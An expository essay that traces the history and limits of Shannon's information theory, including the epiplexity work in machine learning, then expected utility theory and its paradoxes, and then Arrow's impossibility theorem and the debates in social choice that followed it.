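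Shannon replied in 1956 with a one-page editorial called "The Bandwagon". He wrote that information theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments", and that its basic results were "aimed in a very specific direction". He expected some of the concepts to be useful in other fields, but said people would have to establish that through "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification", rather than just translating the words.

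### Information theory in psychology

In 1952, the psychologist W. E. Hick measured how quickly people pressed the right key when one of up to ten lamps lit up. Each time the number of possible lamps doubled, their reaction time rose by roughly the same amount, as we would expect if the brain processed a fixed number of bits per second.

George Miller reviewed several such results in his 1956 article "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two". In one experiment, listeners had to identify tones by pitch. They did well with a few tones, but as the experimenters added more, the mutual information between tone and answer levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones perfectly.

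Miller concluded that short-term memory, by contrast, holds a limited number of "chunks", whatever their information content. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which is 9 bits, or about five words from a list of a thousand, which is about 50 bits. His article did the most to popularize information theory among psychologists, but it also contained good evidence that bits were the wrong unit for the capacity of short-term memory.

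According to Nelson, in *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, applications of this kind declined within a couple of decades. Donald Laming, who had published a book on the information theory of reaction times in 1968, wrote in 2001 that the idea "does not work". In 1961, Pierce had already described much of this literature as "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas", as quoted in Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology* (2016).

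R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist who had attended a weekly seminar on the theory at MIT in the early 1950s, offered an explanation in 2003. Entropy depends only on a list of probabilities, so it stays the same if we swap the symbols. That suits a telephone engineer, who doesn't care which symbol is which. But tones have an order, and some are closer together than others. A listener who confuses each tone with its neighbour can produce the same mutual information as one who confuses it with a tone two octaves away, although a psychologist would want different explanations for the two. Experiments also showed that people's judgments of a tone depend strongly on their previous judgment if the two tones are close, and hardly at all if they are far apart.

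Luce also cited Laming's point that channel capacity is a limit on what people can achieve by encoding very long messages, whereas a subject in an experiment usually responds to one signal at a time. The coding theorem therefore didn't apply, and without it psychologists had no particular reason to measure the mind in bits. They did keep the broader idea of the mind as an information processor with limited capacity.

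### Attempts to put meaning back

In the early 1950s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap tried to define the information in a statement's meaning. They proposed that a statement is more informative the more possibilities it rules out. Suppose Ann and Bob can each be at home or out, and the four possible situations are equally likely. "Ann is at home" rules out two of them and carries 1 bit, while "Ann and Bob are both at home" rules out three and carries 2 bits. In general, a statement s carries −log₂ m(s) bits, where m(s) is the total probability of the situations in which s is true.

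Under Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure, a contradiction carries infinite information because it is true in no situation. They accepted this, on the grounds that a contradiction asserts too much to be true. Logical truths carry no information, and Carnap regarded mathematics as consisting of logical truths, so Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, would carry none. They explained that their measure was meant for an ideal receiver who already knows every logical consequence of what they know.

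Donald MacKay, at King's College London, started instead from what a scientist learns by making a measurement, and in 1950 he presented a theory that gave meaning a central place. Anta (2023), in *Information, meaning and physics*, recounts that Shannon's theory soon eclipsed it. The question of meaning may simply have been harder, rather than crowded out by Shannon's formalization, since neither MacKay nor Bar-Hillel and Carnap produced anything comparable to the coding theorem.

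### Observers with unlimited computing power

Shannon's definition also assumes an ideal receiver, although he seldom mentioned it. Entropy depends on how probable a message is, not on how hard it is to work out. Shannon noted that a machine printing the digits of π has zero entropy, because the receiver could calculate them without any channel. He added that if this was impractical, engineers could treat the digits as random.

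Engineers can usually work around the assumption in this way. Cryptographers can't, because most ciphers are secure only if the codebreaker's computing power is limited. When Shannon applied his theory to secrecy in 1949, he defined a cipher as perfectly secret if seeing the encrypted text doesn't change the probability of any message. This means the mutual information between the message and the encrypted text is zero. The one-time pad achieves this. Alice and Bob share a random string of bits as long as the message, and Alice flips each message bit wherever the string has a 1. To Eve, who sees the encrypted text but not the string, every message of that length is as likely as before.

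Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. For an encrypted text to reveal nothing, every possible message must remain possible, so each message needs a key that would decrypt the text to that message. A key decrypts a given text to only one message, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. To send a gigabyte with perfect secrecy, Alice and Bob would first have to share a gigabyte of key, which they could never use again.

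Ordinary ciphers use a key of perhaps 128 bits, however long the text is. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try every key, and if the message had more than a few dozen letters of English, usually only one key would produce sensible text. By Shannon's measure, which ignores computing time, such a cipher therefore hides almost nothing. But trying every key at a rate of a trillion per second would take about 10 billion billion years.

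In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali repaired the definition by limiting the adversary to polynomial time. They called a cipher semantically secure if whatever an adversary can efficiently work out about a message from the encrypted text, they could have worked out nearly as well without it. In an equivalent version, the adversary picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them chosen by a coin toss, and tries to tell which it is. The cipher is secure if every polynomial-time adversary succeeds with probability at most

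1/2 + ε(k)

where k is the length of the key and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every fixed c.

The new definition exposed a weakness in existing systems. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message. If the same message always produces the same encrypted text, and Eve knows that Alice's message is either "yes" or "no", she can encrypt both and compare. So encryption has to involve some randomness. Goldwasser and Micali described a randomized system and proved it secure, assuming that a certain problem in number theory is hard. This is a weaker guarantee than Shannon's, because the assumption could be false, and a large quantum computer could solve the problem. But the system lets Alice and Bob use short keys.

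### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, want to make a similar repair in machine learning. They identify three statements that follow from Shannon's theory, or seem to, but that fit badly with what happens when people train AI models:

1. **Calculation cannot create information.** If f is a fixed procedure, H(f(X)) is at most H(X). Yet AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess using only the rules and games against itself.
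2. **Order doesn't matter.** The information in X followed by Y equals the information in Y followed by X. Yet it is easy to multiply two primes and hard to recover them from their product, and language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse.
3. **A model can learn no more than the process that generated its data.** Yet an author can decide who the murderer is before writing the clues, whereas a model that predicts the name has to solve the case.

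Shannon's theorems are true, but they describe an observer with unlimited computing power, so none of these contradictions is real. It is unclear how much harm the statements have done. Someone might conclude from the first one that training models on text written by other models is pointless, but developers do this all the time.

To define their alternative, Finzi and colleagues consider all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X, and also generate samples, within a time limit T. They pick the program P* that minimizes

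|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The term |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with time T can find. The rest is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that still looks random to that observer.

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a few random bits into many. If it turns 128 random bits into a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is only 128 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, to any polynomial-time observer, such output has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

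Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice the researchers train neural networks. Their simplest estimate adds up how far a network's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the data, exceeds its final value over the course of training. The estimate is low for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. This estimate is not rigorous. A stricter method is two to ten times slower and usually gives a figure several times smaller, though both methods rank datasets by structure in mostly the same order.

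One test used rows of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The network had to predict the row after 48 steps. One rule produced simple repeating patterns, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Another produced apparent chaos, with high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A third produced moving shapes that interact. The network kept improving on this rule, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are about equally short, so the length of the generating program is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from its output.

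In another test, networks learned from records of chess games. Some saw the moves and then the final position, while others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups were about equally good at chess puzzles, but the networks that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The comparison is fairly clean because the games were the same. But the networks that saw the position first had also practised reading a position before predicting anything, as judging a position requires, so epiplexity may not be the reason they did better.

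Finzi and colleagues also compared kinds of data and found that text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, in which over 99% of the information was random detail. This fits the observation that models trained on text learn skills that transfer widely, but it is weak evidence because text and images differ in many other ways. In a reanalysis of earlier experiments, a method that favours text on which a model's loss is falling fastest gave higher epiplexity and better results on later tasks than ordinary sampling. The higher epiplexity is unsurprising because the estimate depends on how much the loss falls.

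Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task, because the structure a model finds may be irrelevant to that task. Shannon proved that entropy is the exact limit on compression, but Finzi and colleagues prove no comparable theorem connecting epiplexity with what a model will be able to do.

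## Did expected utility theory help or mislead the study of decisions?

Economists justified expected utility, their standard theory of choice under risk, mainly by deriving it from axioms about rational preference, whereas Shannon justified his measure of information by proving what engineers could do with it. Economists have used the theory both to describe how people choose and to advise them how to choose, and mixing these two uses caused a good deal of trouble.

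### Bernoulli's problem

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal and Christiaan Huygens worked out the fair price of a gamble by multiplying each prize by its probability and adding up the results. In 1713, the jurist Nicolas Bernoulli described a game for which this rule gives an absurd answer. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if it happens on the second, four on the third, and so on. The fair price is then

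½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

which is infinite, although hardly anyone would pay even 20 ducats to play.

Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a solution in 1738. An extra ducat matters less to the rich than to the poor, so he proposed that people weigh the usefulness, or utility, of each prize rather than its amount. He assumed that the utility of an extra ducat is inversely proportional to the wealth a person has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. By this rule, the game is worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing else and about six to someone who owns 1,000.

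*Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions* (Jallais, Pradier and Teira) says that Bernoulli meant his rule as advice and recommended it because it agreed with what experienced merchants and insurers already did. The Marquis de Condorcet objected in the 1780s that choosing the logarithm was arbitrary, because many other formulas also make an extra ducat worth less to a rich person.

### Utility from axioms

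John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern avoided Condorcet's objection by not assuming a formula at all. In the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, they started from a person's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with their probabilities. In the form that later became standard, the axioms are:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
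- **Transitivity.** Someone who likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, likes p at least as much as r.
- **Continuity.** If someone prefers p to q and q to r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which one is better. For any probability α above 0 and below 1, someone likes p at least as much as q exactly when they like αp + (1 − α)r at least as much as αq + (1 − α)r.

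For example, if you would rather win a trip to Rome than one to Paris, independence requires you to prefer a coin toss between Rome and Oslo to a coin toss between Paris and Oslo. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list this axiom. HET Website's *The Early Debates* credits Jacob Marschak and Paul Samuelson with proposing it, in 1950 and 1952.

The representation theorem says that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can give each outcome x a number u(x) such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

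Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as it is for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but everything else about u follows from the preferences.

Suppose the most Maria can win is $1,000 and the least is nothing. We can set the utilities of these outcomes at 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between $400 for certain and a 60% chance of $1,000 (and nothing otherwise), then her utility for $400 is 0.6. This number summarizes her choices between gambles. It doesn't mean that $400 would give her 60% as much pleasure as $1,000, or that she calculates anything when she chooses. We also can't use it to compare her gains with another person's.

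Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies when the probabilities are known. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage extended it to events such as elections, for which there may be no agreed probability. He stated axioms for preferences among actions whose outcomes depend on uncertain events. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if they had a utility function and their own probabilities. If Maria prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays $100 if her team wins, she treats rain as more probable. Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle: when two actions have the same outcome in some circumstances, those circumstances shouldn't affect the choice between them. As Giocoli notes in *From Wald to Savage*, maximizing subjective expected utility became part of what economists mean by rational behaviour.

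### Allais's example

In May 1952, supporters and critics of the theory met at a conference in Paris. The French economist Maurice Allais was the most active critic, and the following year he published an example with two choices. The amounts are in millions of francs.

First choice:

- A: 100 for certain
- B: a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing

Second choice:

- C: an 11% chance of 100, otherwise nothing
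- D: a 10% chance of 500, otherwise nothing

Many people choose A and D. No utility function allows this:

1. Preferring A to B means that u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).
2. Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).
3. Preferring D to C means that 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0).
4. Subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100), which contradicts line 2.

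Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, shows how to trace the conflict to independence. Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 500 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. We can then split each option into two parts:

| Option | With probability 11% | With probability 89% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | L | 100 |
| C | 100 | nothing |
| D | L | nothing |

Within each choice, the 89% part is the same for both options, so under independence it should not affect the decision. Both choices then come down to 100 or L, so someone who picks A should also pick C. This argument relies on people treating a lottery within a lottery the same as a single lottery with the same overall probabilities, so in principle one could blame that assumption instead of independence.

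Allais thought that a very prudent person has good reason to choose A and D, because A is the only option that guarantees a large gain. When he tried choices of this kind on Savage in Paris, Savage violated his own theory. Savage later reconsidered by imagining 100 numbered tickets. Option B pays nothing on ticket 1, 500 on tickets 2 to 11 and 100 on the rest, and D is the same except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. In each choice, the two options differ only on the first 11 tickets, where A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D. Savage decided he had made a mistake and switched from D to C.

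Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that if D's prizes were on tickets 91 to 100, the two choices would no longer look identical. Savage could have answered that the arrangement doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the probabilities of the prizes.

### Ellsberg's urn and Rabin's small bets

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is, which suggests that they think red is more likely than black. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No set of probabilities fits both preferences. People seem to dislike bets with unknown odds, and Savage's theory does not allow for this. Moscati and Zappia note in *Between Worlds* that his theory has nonetheless remained the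 mainstream view, although economists have spent forty years developing alternatives that allow for such choices.

Matthew Rabin found a problem with small bets in 2000. Many people would refuse a coin toss that wins them $110 or loses them $100. Economists usually explained such caution by saying that extra money is worth less to people the more they have. Rabin proved that anyone who would refuse this bet at every level of wealth must also refuse a coin toss that loses $1,000 or wins any amount, even billions. If extra dollars never become more valuable as wealth rises, we can show this as follows:

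1. Let D be the utility of the next $110. Because the person always refuses the bet, each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the $110 before it. So an unlimited amount of money is worth at most D(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …), which is 11D.
2. In the other direction, each $110 lost costs at least 11/10 as much as the $110 above it. Losing $990 therefore costs at least D(1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹), which is about 14.9D.
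3. So losing $1,000 is worse than any win could be good.

Rabin also gave examples that don't require people to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Someone who turns down a coin toss to lose $100 or win $105 whenever they have less than $350,000 must, when they have $340,000, also turn down a coin toss to lose $4,000 or win $635,670.

Some economists replied that the axioms don't require outcomes to be levels of total wealth, and that Rabin's conclusion doesn't follow if outcomes are defined as gains and losses. They were right, but economists had usually applied the theory to wealth. Dropping the independence axiom isn't enough to solve the problem, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that similar arguments apply to a wide range of theories without that axiom.

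### A theory precise enough to fail

Expected utility was arguably useful even where it was wrong. Choosing A and D is not obviously odd in itself, and is interesting only because it violates a plausible theory. Because the theory was stated as a list of axioms, researchers knew which of them to suspect. In the 1970s, they systematically varied the amounts and probabilities and found regular patterns in the violations.

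Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported the best-known experiments in the 1979 paper that introduced prospect theory. In their version of Allais's example, the first choice was between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. Mongin reports that 82% of participants took the certain amount in the first choice, 83% took the chance of 2,500 in the second, and 61% did both.

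In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses compared with a reference point, such as what they have now, and losses count for roughly twice as much as equal gains. People also replace each probability p with a decision weight π(p), so the value of a gamble is

Σ π(pᵢ) v(xᵢ)

Kahneman and Tversky's results fit this formula if π(0.66) + π(0.34) is less than 1, which means that people give two chances that add up to certainty less total weight than certainty itself. The theory also explains why people turn down Rabin's small bets, because losing $100 can hurt more than winning $110 pleases. This doesn't imply that they would also turn down a bet that could win them billions.

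Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (2023) describes expected utility as superseded by theories of this kind. Recent large experiments mostly support these theories as descriptions of how people choose. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated 94% of the results, though often with smaller effects. The pattern in Allais's own example is less reliable. Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues reviewed 81 experiments in 2022 and found that it tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and that it reverses at some probabilities.

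Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between gambles in nearly 10,000 problems and trained neural networks to predict them. Networks restricted to the form of prospect theory did better than those restricted to expected utility. But with enough data, the best predictions came from networks that let the value of one gamble depend on the other, which neither theory allows. Prospect theory may therefore end up like expected utility, as a simple theory whose exceptions researchers can describe precisely.

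### Why it took so long

On a less favourable reading, the theory's prestige let economists ignore Allais for a quarter of a century. Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, dates the theory's dominance from the early 1950s to the 1990s. According to Jallais and colleagues, most economists regarded Allais's example as an anecdote by the end of the 1950s. The theory's influential supporters included Milton Friedman and Savage at Chicago and Marschak at the Cowles Commission, a leading centre for mathematical economics. Zappia, in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, discusses economists who kept objecting to Savage's treatment of uncertainty, but they remained a minority.

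The delay had other causes besides prestige. In Allais's 1952 poll, 46% of the 101 respondents whose answers he analysed violated the theory in his main example, but he didn't publish this figure until 1979. Mongin adds that economists rarely ran experiments, and that the psychologists who did took little interest in axioms.

Some of the theory's supporters accepted it because of arguments, not just because it was fashionable. Samuelson was a severe critic of it until 1950. Friedman and Savage had argued that people buy both insurance and lottery tickets because the value of extra money first falls and then rises as they get richer. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017) quotes Samuelson's answer: "there’s as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal." He changed his mind after Savage wrote to him with a better argument.

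Historians disagree about whether economists saved the theory by turning it from a description into a recommendation. Jallais and colleagues write that Savage made this change after Allais got him to make choices that violated the theory. Mongin found in the proceedings of the Paris conference that Marschak and Samuelson were defending the theory only as a standard of rationality before Allais's example circulated. Samuelson called the theory "rather insignificant" as an explanation of how real people behave. Allais agreed that it explained real behavior poorly, but he meant his example to show that a rational person could violate it.

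Mongin has the better evidence. Savage did change his view, having defended the theory as a description in 1948, but the change was well under way by 1952. The two uses still supported each other. In 1952, Friedman and Savage argued that the appeal of independence as a principle was indirect evidence that people follow it. As long as economists thought violations were mistakes that people would correct on reflection, they could keep using the theory to describe behaviour.

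Researchers could test whether people would correct choices that violated the theory. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon reported that business executives moved towards the theory when he interviewed them about their choices. Paul Slovic and Tversky suspected that the interviewer might have persuaded them. In 1974, they replaced the interview with a written argument for the view opposite to each person's own, then let people choose again, and 17 of 29 chose as Allais would have. These studies were too small to settle the matter. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky studied only how people behaved, not whether they were rational. Allais's example therefore became famous while researchers were losing interest in the question he had designed it to answer.

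Allais needed the axioms of expected utility theory to state his objection clearly, so they did little to hide the theory's failures. Economists probably did more harm by excusing the theory's bad predictions on the grounds that it gave good advice.

### Is it irrational to violate the axioms?

Defenders of the axioms, including some who expect advanced AI systems to maximize a utility function, often argue that anyone who violates them can lose money for nothing. The argument works best for transitivity. Suppose Ben prefers a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry, and an apple to a banana. He starts with an apple and pays a cent to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. He has his apple back but is three cents poorer. Philosophers call Ben a money pump because someone could repeat these trades as often as they liked.

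If Ben knows what is coming, he can refuse the first trade. Philosophers have designed more complex sequences of offers that also work against people who plan ahead, although these need extra assumptions about how such people reason. The argument is still a fairly good reason to avoid cyclic preferences.

Completeness is harder to defend in this way. Suppose Ben can't decide between a job in law and a job in music, and a law job that paid $1,000 more wouldn't settle it. He could swap the better-paid law job for the music job, then swap the music job for the original law job, and end up $1,000 worse off. But he doesn't have to make either swap, and he can protect himself by never accepting something worse than an option he has already given up. Calling this policy irrational requires assuming that past options shouldn't affect present choices. Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory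 without completeness in 1962. In later versions, a person can have a set of utility functions, and prefers one option to another only when it has higher utility under all of them.

The argument for independence relies on a similar assumption. Suppose Carla prefers A to B and D to C, and also prefers 100 million francs for certain to L. She enters a game that ends with nothing 89% of the time and otherwise gives her either 100 million or L. Taking the 100 million amounts to option C, and taking L amounts to D. Before the game she prefers D, so she pays a little to have L as her prize. If the game doesn't end with nothing, she can now have 100 million for certain, so she pays again to switch, although she could have had the 100 million without paying anything.

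Carla loses money because she ignores the risk she has already taken. In 1989, Mark Machina argued that a rational person needn't ignore it. He described a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss, but Benjamin says their mother should toss again because she still prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat. She can reasonably answer that he has had his chance. If Carla likewise sticks to her original plan because of the risk she has already taken, she pays only once and gets what she wanted.

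A defender of independence can reply that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat", and the mother's preferences then satisfy the axiom. This seems reasonable in her case. But we could also describe Allais's "nothing" in option B as "nothing, after turning down 100 million for certain", and the choices in his example would no longer violate independence either. We could make almost any choices fit the axioms this way unless we first limit which differences between outcomes a rational person may care about, and the theorem doesn't provide those limits.

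## Did Arrow's framework narrow the study of collective choice?

Expected utility theory describes the preferences of one person. In 1948, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a group could have equally orderly preferences. He proved that it can't under some conditions that seem mild. His theorem set the agenda for social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. But his framework ignored how much each person gains or loses, because economists had already decided that nobody could compare one person's gains or losses with another's.

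### Where the question came from

Until the 1930s, many economists judged policies by the utilitarian test of whether the winners gained more welfare than the losers lost. Lionel Robbins persuaded most of them that comparing welfare between people had no scientific basis, since "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". They fell back on the Pareto criterion, by which a change is an improvement if it makes everyone better off. Sen (1999) complains in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that this criterion is useless for questions of distribution, where some people gain and others lose. In 1938, Abram Bergson suggested that economists could still rank policies with a "social welfare function" based on ethical judgements from outside economics.

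Arrow spent the summer of 1948 at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. Analysts there were applying game theory to conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union, so they needed a utility function for each country. In Kelly's *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (1987), Arrow recalled that the philosopher Olaf Helmer was troubled by this because a country is not an individual. Arrow told him that Bergson had dealt with the problem, and Helmer asked Arrow to write an explanation.

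Arrow replaced everyone's utilities with rankings because he thought utilities contained no information beyond a ranking. He then looked for a rule to combine the rankings. Majority voting failed, so he tried others, and within a few weeks he had proved that no rule would work.

### Arrow's conditions

In Arrow's framework, n people each rank the same alternatives, which could be candidates, policies or ways of distributing income. A rule F turns any list of individual rankings into one social ranking:

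F(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ) = R

All the rankings can include ties but not cycles. Arrow also required four things of the rule, given here in their modern form:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a social ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Pareto condition.** If everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
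- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences society always follows, whatever the others want.

The theorem is that if there are at least three alternatives and finitely many people, no rule meets all four conditions.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Suppose three voters rank three candidates as follows:

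| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So whichever candidate wins, a majority prefers another candidate.

The Borda count never produces a cycle. With four candidates, each voter gives four points to their favourite, three to the next, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) shows how this rule violates independence. If one voter ranks the candidates ABCD and two rank them BACD, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves B to last place, A beats B by 10 points to 9, although no voter has changed which of the two they prefer.

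### Why the conditions conflict

We can prove the theorem using decisive groups. A group is decisive if, for every pair x and y, society ranks x above y whenever everyone in the group does. The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive. The proof then shows that smaller and smaller groups are decisive, down to a single person.

1. **Power over one pair spreads to every pair.** Suppose society ranks A above B when everyone in group G prefers A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. By unrestricted domain, we can consider a case where everyone in G ranks A first, B second and C third, while everyone else puts B above both A and C. Society ranks A above B by assumption and B above C by the Pareto condition, so it ranks A above C. We didn't specify how the others compare A with C. By independence, G therefore gets its way on A against C whatever they think. Similar arguments cover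 all the other pairs, so G is decisive.
2. **A decisive group of two or more contains a smaller one.** Split the group into two parts. Let everyone in the first part vote like voter 1 in the table, everyone in the second part like voter 2, and everyone else like voter 3. Both parts prefer B to C, so society does too. If society also ranks B above A, the second part has got its way against everyone else, and by step 1 it is decisive. Otherwise A is at least as good as B, which is better than C, so society ranks A above C. Only the first part wants that, so the first part is decisive.
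3. **Repeat step 2.** Since the population is finite, we end up with a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

The proof of Arrow's theorem depends heavily on independence, which lets us draw conclusions about every case from a few convenient ones. Arrow adopted it because it seemed natural. He told Kelly that if he had realized how crucial it was, he "might have been more disturbed".

### Restricting the preferences

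Not every combination of preferences arises in practice. In 1948, Duncan Black showed that majority voting works if voters judge the alternatives along a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby likes warm best, then hot, then cold. Warm porridge beats both hot and cold by two votes to one.

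Black called such preferences single-peaked, because each voter has a favourite point on the scale and likes alternatives less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority voting always produces a proper ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. Arrow had found the same result independently but was slow to write it up.

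Black's result doesn't help when people are dividing something up. Suppose three people vote on how to share $90, and each wants as much as possible. A split of $60, $30 and $0 loses to a split of $0, $60 and $30, which loses to a split of $30, $0 and $60. That third split loses to the first. Many questions that interest welfare economists are of this kind.

### What rankings leave out

Amartya Sen argued that Arrow's conditions conflict because the framework allows too little information. *Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce, 2021) gives an extreme example. Four kindergarten children prefer x to y, and a fifth prefers y to x. Knowing only this, we might choose x. Then we learn that the four would get 1,001 toys under x instead of 1,000, while the fifth has an illness that will kill her under x but not under y. The rankings haven't changed, but almost everyone would now choose y.

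It might seem enough to replace the rankings with cardinal utilities, which also measure how strongly each person prefers one thing to another. In 1970, Sen proved that this makes no difference unless we can compare one person's utilities with another's. Suppose two policies have these effects:

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 10 | 7 |
| Bob's utility | 2 | 4 |

X has the higher total, by 12 to 11. But if Ann's and Bob's utilities aren't comparable, the unit for Bob's utilities is arbitrary. We could multiply his figures by 10, and then Y would win by 47 to 30. A rule that uses only meaningful information can't depend on the choice of unit.

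The same is true of any other rule. By changing the zero and the unit of Bob's scale, we can turn his utilities for X and Y into any two numbers, as long as the one for Y stays higher. So when we look at two alternatives at a time, as independence requires, we can learn only who prefers which from non-comparable utilities. Arrow's framework already contained that information, so his theorem still applies.

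Comparability does make a difference, even without cardinal utilities. Suppose we know only that Bob is worse off than Ann under both policies. We can then choose Y, because it is better for the worst-off person. This rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, provided we restate independence in terms of people's levels of welfare under the two policies. The comparisons also needn't be precise. Sen remarks that we can be confident Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost in total.

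John Harsanyi had taken another route in 1955. He supposed that each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that society's do too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. He proved that society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it concerns one set of preferences at a time, and the weights can change when the preferences do. It also doesn't determine the weights, so we still have to compare Ann's utility with Bob's to choose them.

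Harsanyi derives utilities from people's choices between gambles. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) doubts that attitudes to risk should matter in an election that involves no gambles. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society need not obey the independence axiom of expected utility. Like the mother in Machina's example, many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to favour someone outright, but Harsanyi's formula never ranks the coin toss above both outright choices.

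### Did the theorem hold back welfare economics?

According to the economist William Baumol, statements about welfare economics had begun to resemble "obituary notices" by the mid-1960s. Paul Samuelson tried to defend Bergson's approach by pointing out that a society has only one actual set of preferences. He thought Arrow's independence condition was irrelevant because it compares what a rule does with different sets.

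In 1976, Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved similar theorems for a single set of preferences. Their proofs needed a stronger condition called neutrality, which requires society to treat two pairs of alternatives alike if people's preferences follow the same pattern in both. This is hard to accept because it requires the same verdict when a rich Peter gives money to a poor Paul as when a poor Peter gives money to a rich Paul, since Paul gains and Peter loses in both cases. Samuelson ridiculed the condition with an example about sharing chocolates, but many economists took the new theorems as a further defeat for him.

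Pearce blames logical positivism, the doctrine that only verifiable statements have meaning. He argues that it led economists to dismiss richer information about welfare as meaningless, and then to mistake the result for a paradox about democracy. The committee that awarded Sen the 1998 economics prize noted in the Nobel Prize's *Press release* that refusing to compare people's welfare had "precluded saying anything worthwhile about inequality".

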